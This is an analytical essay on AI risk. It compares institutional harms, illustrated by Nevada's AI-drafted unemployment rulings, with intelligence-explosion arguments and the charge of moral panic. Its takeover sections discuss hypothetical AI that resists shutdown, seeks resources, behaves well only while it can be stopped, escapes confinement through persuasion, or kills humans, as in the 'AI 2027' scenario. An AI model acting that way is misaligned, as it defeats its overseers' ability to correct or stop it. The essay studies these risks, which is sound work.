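# Social and technological risks from AI, the intelligence explosion and the charge of moral panic

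## Three ways of describing danger from AI

There are three main positions in the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people expect the gravest danger to come from an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability. Recursive self-improvement would drive this rise, as AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. They fear it would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Others call this fear a moral panic, the sociologists' term for a public reaction that is out of proportion to the harm from a supposed threat. A third group studies the use of AI in offices, courts, markets and professions, and holds that it does serious damage whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

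These positions do not all answer the same question, although they often appear as rivals. A case from an American state government shows why.

### An appeal in Nevada

People who are refused unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and writes a decision within 30 days. In August 2024 state officials approved a contract with Google for a tool that takes over much of the writing. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, published by The Nevada Independent in March 2026, describes how the software processes the hearing record and the documents, checks the relevant state law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign.

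The system uses a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words. According to Gizmodo's 2024 article on the plan, *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the model retrieves relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals before it writes. A referee who disagrees with a draft revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

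In 2023 the agency faced more than 40,000 pending appeals left over from the pandemic, and people who wait months for a decision can fall behind on the mortgage. By its director's count, however, staff had already reduced the backlog to fewer than 5,000 when Google got the contract. It is hard to establish how much the tool has helped since then. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, says the tool cuts decision time by up to 75 per cent. That figure can hardly describe routine use, because in March 2026 the launch was still weeks away after accuracy had fallen short in testing. Estimates of the checking time have also risen. Carl Stanfield, the agency's IT administrator, gave three to five minutes in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and a spokesperson later gave 10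 to 30.

The agency has since begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had yet reviewed how often it failed. Lawmakers had also heard of claimants who could not reach a person during an appeal, though those complaints do not show that the tool was to blame.

Someone who fears an intelligence explosion would find little to fear in this office, because the tool drafts rulings and takes no part in AI research. They would see the danger in the laboratories that build the next models. They might still notice that the office's safeguard is a person who can tell a sound ruling from an unsound one. It is not obvious who could make that judgment about work beyond the ability of the best humans.

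A critic of moral panic would start with the press coverage. *Wrong answers, faster*, Bryan Driscoll's opinion column in The Nevada Independent, ran under a headline about the state's "new unemployment AI overlord", with a line below it about a robot deciding the reader's fate in five minutes, though a referee signs every ruling. The critic would add that slow human decisions also hurt people. Amy Perez, who oversaw the modernisation of unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that some risk is unavoidable with both humans and AI, and that the test is whether the tool does at least as well as a person.

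Driscoll's argument below the headline relies on automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's recommendation even when contrary evidence is in front of them. He also points out that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck in a process designed for speed. Neither point depends on an overlord, so a reader can reject the headline and still accept his argument.

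People who study institutional harm start from that argument. The contract with Google required a tool whose decisions state workers would judge correct nine times out of ten. Suppose it handles 1,000 appeals at exactly that standard, so that 100 drafts are wrong. If referees catch 80 of them, 20 wrong rulings go out; if hurried referees catch only half, 50 do. The software is the same in both cases and only the attention of the people around it differs. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services put the difficulty to Gizmodo: the agency saves the time it hopes to save only if the review is cursory. (The sum does not show that claimants are worse off than before. For that one would need the error rate of referees working alone.)

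This sort of danger is a sociotechnical risk, meaning that it comes from the combination of a technology with the people and organisations that use it and the rules they work under. It is also a diffuse risk if it consists of many small harms caused by many actors.

### Offices, tribunals and courts

The usual way to correct an institution's mistakes is to have another institution review its work. For example, a reviewer checks an office's decision, a tribunal hears the appeal, and a court hears the appeal from the tribunal. Layered institutions are arranged this way, so that one layer's output is the next layer's input. Layering catches errors when each layer examines the case afresh, but if a layer simply adopts what the one below has written, the error passes upward and gains the higher layer's authority.

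Under Nevada's unemployment law, as the Nevada Legislature publishes it, the Administrator makes the determination, and a claimant has 11 days to appeal to an Appeal Tribunal, which in practice means the referee. The next appeal is to a Board of Review, but a party has a right to that appeal only if the tribunal changed the agency's determination. If the tribunal upheld a refusal, the Board chooses whether to take the case. After that, the case can go to the district court, which decides only questions of law and treats the Board's findings of fact as "conclusive" if evidence supports them and there is no fraud. In an opinion on FindLaw, a Nevada appellate court applies the same rule and requires "substantial evidence".

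So the tool is used at the stage where the facts are established. The person who reviews the draft is also the tribunal, so a single reading serves as two of the usual checks. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, warned in Gizmodo that a court may be unable to overturn a ruling that rests on a fact the model invented. The statute is slightly less restrictive than that, since a finding with no evidence behind it can be challenged. A subtler mistake, such as a summary that omits one witness's account, is more likely to survive, because some evidence still supports the finding and the court must let it stand. The Board could correct the mistake, and may even order new evidence, but only if it takes the case.

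British public bodies are also introducing AI at different stages of their decisions. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reported that immigration judges may use Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to summarise bundles of evidence and fill in decision templates, but not to analyse the evidence. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes how the benefits department is testing a model that helps choose which claims staff should re-examine.

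### Misuse, accident and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts tended to sort AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so the remedy is to restrain the user or repair the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add a structural perspective by asking how a technology changes the situation in which people act. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. With an avalanche,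 they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

An apparent accident can also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, although later investigations showed that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Commentators had blamed its vision system, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

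*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar division into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted) and systemic risk, which arises from AI's place in larger social systems and which no single actor intended. Grey and Segerie concede that most real risks mix these causes. Benefits offices provide examples of all three original categories. A cyberattack that cut British claimants off from online services was probably misuse of AI, according to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who based this on the speed and nature of the activity (HotNews.ro, *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie*). Nevada's tool cited the wrong statute in tests, which is an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and the hurried referee is an example of structural risk.

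Calling a harm "structural" can let people off too lightly. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. Anyone who calls a harm structural still has to say who could have chosen differently. In Nevada, for example, somebody chose the accuracy target and the time allowed for review.

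### Two senses of "distinguish"

Whether the social and technological risks of AI can be distinguished from an intelligence explosion is one question, and whether both can be distinguished from a moral panic is another. An intelligence explosion and institutional harm are both ways AI could cause damage, so one can ask whether either could occur without the other and whether one contributes to the other.

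To call a worry a moral panic is to claim that the public reaction is out of proportion to the evidence. This may be true of one person and not of another who worries about the same thing. Someone may also panic about a real danger or stay calm about one that deserves alarm. Evidence that newspapers exaggerate is therefore little guide to what AI will do, and an argument that an intelligence explosion is possible does not make every frightened article reasonable. The charge can apply to fears about the use of AI in benefits offices as well as to fears about superintelligence.

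Writers on AI risk have usually distinguished existential risks from social ones by size instead. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that they use scope and severity, meaning how far the harm reaches and whether humanity could recover. Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, made this distinction in 2023 when he said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious" in the way his were. But the size of a harm is a poor guide to its cause, because a large harm may consist of many small ones.

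### Four questions for any harm

Questions about cause and evidence do more of the sorting. The following list is this reference's own, and it applies to each kind of harm in turn:

- Would it occur if AI capability stopped at today's level?
- Must the AI pursue aims of its own?
- Does the damage come in one event or build up?
- Can anyone observe it now?

Imagining that AI stops improving separates harms that require more capable AI from those that require only wider use of existing AI. Nevada's tool would still produce some wrong drafts if every laboratory closed tomorrow, and other states could still buy one like it. An intelligence explosion, by definition, could not happen without further improvement. But better AI would not necessarily fix the institutional harm. If referees stop checking its drafts, a tool that errs in 2 per cent of appeals lets through 20 wrong rulings in 1,000, the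 same number as a tool that errs in 10 per cent with referees who catch four mistakes in five.

The question about aims separates a system that works against people from one that is merely wrong. In the classic scenarios that Kasirzadeh reviews, a superintelligence pursues some goal and removes humans because they stand in its way. A language model can misread a transcript without having any such goal. Capability is also separate from aims, since a far more powerful system with no aims of its own could do great damage if a person used it to pursue theirs.

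Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, an abrupt and large catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes collapse. Wrong benefit rulings accumulate, but the claim that they could ever contribute to a collapse is much stronger and needs separate evidence. A danger can involve both a build-up and a single event, because accumulative risk also ends with a shock that triggers the collapse.

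Whether a harm has been observed bears most directly on the charge of panic. People can count cases of a harm already under way, but they can judge a future one only by arguments and early signs, which may be strong or weak. Observable harms may still go unobserved. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found 8,000 automated decisions or letters in the pension service that left out findings in the claimant's favour. Nevada has no such count for its AI-drafted rulings, and making one may become harder. State law requires the agency to keep the record of an appeal for only six months after the decision if nobody seeks further review, and the legislature will not take up Neal's oversight bill until its session opens in February 2027. Unless the agency keeps its files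 longer than required, the records of some of the earliest AI-drafted rulings may no longer exist when auditors look for them.

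## The case that an intelligence explosion matters most

Auditing an institution's decisions helps only if someone still has time to act on the findings. People who think an intelligence explosion matters most believe that advanced AI could leave no time to do so. They argue that AI doing AI research could improve faster than anyone can follow, and that a system far more capable than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

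### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was hopeful, and his abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

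Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had described the intelligence explosion but ignored its most disturbing consequences. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, doubted that anyone could confine a superintelligent machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He also distrusted rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought that laws against building it would fail too, because a country that obeyed them would let someone else build it first.

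That last claim, about institutions, has only partial historical support. Governments have renounced some weapons that offered an advantage, as in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

I. J. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date has passed, which counts against his forecasting more than against his mechanism. The mechanism also has a gap, because Good gave a reason to think the machine could design a better one but none to think each improvement would arrive sooner than the last. If each step is much harder than the one before, machines could keep improving themselves while progress slows.

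### When AI does the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the problem with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. At first the available computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

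Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

An equation from the economics of growth expresses this more generally. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work the same computers can do, and let E be research effort:

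dS/dt = S^(1−b) × E^a

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent a measures the returns to effort. Doubling effort doubles the speed if a is 1 and less than doubles it if a is lower, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, E^a / S^b, which falls as software improves unless research effort rises.

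If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so effort E grows in proportion to S and the growth rate becomes S^(a−b). Each doubling of S then changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(a−b), and the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. Growth accelerates when a exceeds b, slows when b exceeds a, and stays exponential when they are equal.

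With a = 1 and a first doubling of six months, a modest difference in b leads to very different futures:

| | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 28.5 months |
| All ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) | 35 months | 60 months | 148 months |

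When b is 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would fit into about 46 months. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software by then. That cannot happen, so something missing from the equation would have to stop the growth first.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive the same rule in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's paper. In their notation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last, where β is b and λα is a. λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and α is the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than from computing power for experiments. Their central estimates amount to a = 0.3 and b = 0.25. With these values, growth accelerates only slightly, as each doubling takes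 about 0.97 times as long as the last. The doubling time would halve after 20 doublings, compared with five in the table's fastest column.

Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of a to b, which Davidson and Houlden call r. One can estimate r by counting how many times software doubled in the past each time total research effort doubled. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, the research group Epoch AI's figure for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3, to 1.7 and finally to 1.2, because computing power would stay fixed and the easy ideas would run out. Each step is a judgment, and a slightly harsher one at any point would have put r below 1, where growth slows. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and use a range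 from 0.4 to 3.6.

They also add a ceiling on how good software can get, with r falling steadily as software approaches it. Starting from 1.2, r drops to 1 when software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the ceiling. So in their central case, most of the extra speed comes at the start, from automation itself, and the feedback loop adds rather little. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. They estimate that this would make software progress about eight times faster, with a range from two to 32.

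Simulations over all these ranges gave a probability of about 60 per cent that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about 20 per cent that they would produce more than ten. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and tell readers not to trust the exact numbers.

Software progress could be fast even while it was slowing down. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next three doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. The slowdown would be little help to an institution that needs several years to respond.

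### What the equation leaves out

The simple equation has no term for computing power, experiments or data from the real world. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and they share a limited number of chips. Davidson and Houlden include computing power for experiments but hold it constant, and they assume extra thinking can always make up for some of the shortage. If it cannot, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

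Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps less if the informative experiments are always as large as the newest models. Training a new model also takes time, perhaps months. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which some of the AI's improvements go toward shortening training, and the headline probabilities changed by only a percentage point or two.

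Data may limit progress more in some fields than in others. A program can test its own code in seconds, but showing that a new drug works takes months or years in the laboratory and the clinic. AI research is mostly code, which is one reason people expect automation to succeed there early. An AI that had mastered AI research would not necessarily be able to cure diseases or run a factory by reasoning alone.

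Some of the omitted factors would speed up progress. For example, companies would probably go on buying chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that if the software loop stalls, AI could still accelerate progress by improving chip technology, and later by automating the whole chain of production. Such an explosion might start more gradually. It would also spread power across many countries and industries, whereas a software explosion would probably concentrate it in one company or country.

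Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. Their figures therefore describe how fast progress would be if people chose not to intervene, and are not evidence that intervention would be impossible.

### Goals and capability

Rapid progress would be welcome if the resulting AI reliably did what people wanted. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that an AI would behave well just because it was capable.

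Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his well-known example, a system could be brilliant at planning and have no goal except making paperclips. The thesis implies that we cannot assume a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it, but it does not show that bad goals are likely.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Suppose an AI system's only aim is to clear the backlog of appeals in Nevada. It would fail if someone switched it off or gave it another aim, and it would do better with more computers and more skill. It therefore has a reason to resist interference and acquire resources, even though nobody told it to do either. In a weak system these tendencies are a nuisance, because a person can still switch it off. The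 argument also applies better to open-ended goals than to modest ones, such as finishing one letter by lunchtime, for which extra resources are of little use.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that bad goals are likely in a superintelligence, not just possible. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different internal goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured a taste for energy-rich food but produced people who buy sweeteners containing no energy. They think a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly have goals other than human welfare, and would kill everyone as a side effect of achieving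 them.

The weak point is how closely AI training resembles natural selection. Developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again, whereas natural selection involved no such inspection or correction along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this advantage is much too small, because developers understand so little of what they find inside. People who accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence can still disagree with them about that.

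### No time to correct mistakes

Testing is also limited because, as Bostrom pointed out, a system with bad goals would have reason to behave well while people could still stop it. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test extensively on the ground but cannot bring back if a fault appears in space.

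The trouble becomes severe in a fast take-off, an intelligence explosion that takes hours to a few years, too fast for institutions to respond. Courts, regulators and legislatures mostly learn from failures. Somebody is harmed and complains, an investigation finds the cause, and a rule changes. Suppose that a legislature reviews AI every two years and that software improves as in the table's fastest column. At the first review, the software is more than 30 times better than at the start. Under the equation, it becomes infinitely good before the second review. A real system would hit some limit before then, but the legislature would still be writing rules for systems that had already been replaced.

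Estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion would happen vary widely. According to Davidson and Houlden, Bostrom was uncertain but thought it plausible that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Yudkowsky in 2013 allowed for anything from seconds to years. Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which relies on recent evidence from machine learning, is more conservative than Bostrom's.

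*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, presents the argument as a story with a timeline. At the start of 2027, AI systems carry out research tasks under human direction. They then run open-ended research programmes, and finally improve themselves faster than people can follow. The fictional company that built them finds signs that its best system is working against it, while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can monitor, but a handful of people end up with immense power.

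Davidson and Houlden read the story's research supplement as giving a median forecast of eight months from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another five months to superintelligence in every field. They judge this to be about ten years of progress in 13 months, and give a probability of roughly 20 per cent to anything faster.

A detailed scenario is a bad way to estimate probabilities. Muehlhauser (2012), setting out an earlier version of the case, declined to tell detailed stories because a story can be improbable even when each step is probable. Ten steps that each have a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before, have only a 35 per cent chance of all happening. But a scenario can be wrong about the year and the company and still describe a real difficulty. *AI 2027* is most useful for showing how the decision to slow down might fall to a few executives who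 have incomplete evidence and are worried about a competitor.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) examined how people who build AI see these arguments. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

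The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that an intelligence explosion would amplify every other risk. A researcher at a non-profit said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 interviews people worried that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind, and in six they raised the danger that whoever automated research first could gain a permanent lead over everyone else.

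Yet 16 of the 25 interviews also contained technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least nine must have contained both those doubts and the fear of amplification. Evidently, people can worry about AI that speeds up AI research without expecting runaway growth. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. A researcher at a leading company objected to treating recursive improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day, because the change looked gradual to him.

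Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched sceptical predictions fail first-hand. Some participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress and attract people who already hold this view. Academics described a culture in which talking about an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot.

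The study is a poor guide to how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. They found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and others through recommendations and a training programme in AI safety, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews do offer reasons, though, and one of them matters for oversight. Of the 20 people with a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models for internal use if the models could do AI research, and outsiders would find it hard to correct a system's mistakes if they did not know it existed.

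### Extinction and smaller harms

People who fear extinction disagree about how much attention diffuse harms deserve. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples" from the point of view of humankind as a whole. The same reasoning applies to harms he was not discussing, such as wrong rulings by AI in benefits offices. A society can compensate the victims of those rulings and change the rules, but it can do neither after extinction. On this view, a small reduction in the chance of extinction may be worth more than removing a large present harm.

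The comparison depends on a probability that nobody has measured. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Someone who puts the risk near one in a million and gives no extra weight to the loss of future generations could reasonably spend the money on the benefits office.

Other prominent people with this fear warn of both dangers. In 2023, Hinton ranked Gebru's concerns below his own. A year later, he, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which lists large-scale social harms and malicious uses alongside an irreversible loss of human control. These positions are consistent, since someone can think one danger is worse than another and want governments to deal with both.

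They have a further reason, which is that an intelligence explosion could amplify AI's social harms. If automated research produces a new generation of AI every few months, a benefits agency may replace its drafting tool before anyone has measured the old one's errors. The agency would then have more wrong rulings to find and less time to find them, even if no AI pursued goals of its own.

### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

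Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the limits on how quickly AI changes society lie outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. Adoption requires people to change their habits and organisations to rearrange work and learn what goes wrong. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This kind of change took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

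They believe that slow adoption also slows invention, because developers learn from real-world use. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to collect evidence of safety mile by mile. If that is typical, even a lab full of AI researchers working nonstop would soon have to wait for results from outside the lab.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on a discussion forum in 2026, accepts much of the argument about slow adoption but denies that it settles the matter. It argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and reveals little about the technology itself. The post gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which by its account had written about 90 per cent of its own code. Writing code is only part of research, but the example shows why AI companies may be an exception to slow adoption. They can be the first to use their own systems, and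 they need no permission from a hospital or a state legislature to use them in research. A feedback loop in software could therefore run inside these companies while most workplaces had yet to adopt AI.

An AI that is capable in a laboratory would still have to gain power outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that people can prevent AI from gaining it. According to the forum reply, intelligence helps to acquire power, and an AI with goals could hire people and other AIs to act for it. Vinge's argument about the prisoner relies on the same possibility.

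The two sides disagree about how much protection slow adoption offers. Nevada's tool took more than a year and a half to get from contract to launch. Delays like this limit how quickly offices can hand authority to AI, but they would give little protection against a system that gained access by breaking into computers or deceiving the people who run them.

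## The case that fear of AI is a moral panic

Some sceptics focus less on AI itself than on the people who fear it. They argue that so many people became alarmed at about the same time because AI has set off a moral panic, much as radio, comic books and television once did.

### Where the idea comes from

At Easter 1964 groups of young people called mods and rockers scuffled in the English seaside town of Clacton, and national newspapers gave the fighting lurid coverage. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the reaction in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He described a pattern in which some person, group or event comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it through stereotypes, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" condemn it, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The threat then fades from view or gets worse, and sometimes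 new laws remain. Cohen called the people at the centre of such an episode folk devils.

Stuart Hall and colleagues developed the idea in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of British alarm about "mugging". They used the term moral panic for cases where the official reaction was "out of all proportion" to the threat, and where police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors all described the threat in nearly the same terms. They also thought such panics won public support for a more coercive state. Their case was harder to make than Cohen's because muggers do injure people, and the criminologist P. J. Waddington soon disputed both their statistics and their view of how people ought to react to violent robbery.

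Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a book first published in 1994, gave five criteria for recognising one:

- Concern: some event or conduct makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and fairly united.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat from it.
- Volatility: the alarm appears suddenly and can vanish as quickly.

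Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, treats this as the American version of the theory and Cohen's as the British one. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list omits an essential part of Cohen's idea, which is that people in a moral panic search their souls and take the conduct as a symptom of a wider decline. They say "It's not just this," and then point to absent fathers or the collapse of authority.

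### Radio, comics and television

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be very happy for their children to listen to a radio play instead of using their phones.

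*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses this episode to introduce a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a technology that has suddenly become popular, usually out of concern for children. Politicians gain credit for standing up to an industry and ask scientists for a solution. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. They begin by asking whether the technology harms all children, and only slowly get to asking which children it harms, through which content and in which circumstances. Before they finish, another technology arrives and public worry shifts to it.

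Comic books went through the cycle in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictions on their content. Teenage aggression continued, and later critics blamed it on television, video games and YouTube.

Orben, a psychologist, complains that research was too slow to guide anyone's decisions. She does not conclude that all these fears were false. Her examples concern what children do in their free time, so they apply better to worries about chatbot companions than to worries about AI in a tribunal or a research laboratory.

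### Fear of AI in general

People who call fear of AI a moral panic make at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The broadest claim covers nearly every fear about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied it to the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do awful things. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a moral panic. He accepted that many of these technologies also led to bad outcomes, but thought that panic inflates legitimate concerns and makes it harder to deal with the serious ones.

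He also explained how bad laws might follow. In his account of American Prohibition, sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol, and bootleggers made fortunes once the ban had removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, he said, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from rules that keep out new companies. This is his best argument, because it holds even if the Baptists are right about the danger. A trillion-dollar company could easily pay ten million dollars for a licence, but that price would put a company with twelve employees out of business.

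Andreessen's argument that AI could not turn on people is weaker. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program is not alive, and it still protects its queen because losing the queen usually means losing the game. Instrumental convergence requires only that kind of behaviour. Andreessen had a better point when he asked what would falsify the fear and how anyone would know that the danger was close. Davidson and Houlden's ratio r partly answers him, since researchers can at least try to measure it, but it concerns how fast software improves, not what the software would do.

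*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper from the Abundance Institute, focuses on the press. In 2022 journalists were writing about copyright and student cheating. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and by June the cover of Time read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues see this as a contest in which journalists had to outdo each previous headline. They acknowledge that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics have made level-headed arguments.

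They also list signs of a technopanic, including talk of end times, allusions to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation and failure to discuss trade-offs. Most of these signs cannot distinguish true warnings from false ones, because someone warning truthfully of an enormous danger might well sound apocalyptic and call for sweeping regulation. Failure to discuss trade-offs, however, is a fault whether or not the warning is true. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war. Anyone who proposes that has to justify the harm it could cause, however dangerous AI may be.

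### Fear of superintelligence

Other critics make the charge only against talk of superintelligence. They may think that wrong benefit rulings deserve alarm but a machine takeover does not. A similar distinction applied in Britain in the early 1990s. Garland judges that the fear of satanic ritual abuse of children was apparently entirely a delusion, although people went to prison because of it, while ordinary neglect and violence against children were real. A person could consistently dismiss the stories about satanists and still campaign against child abuse.

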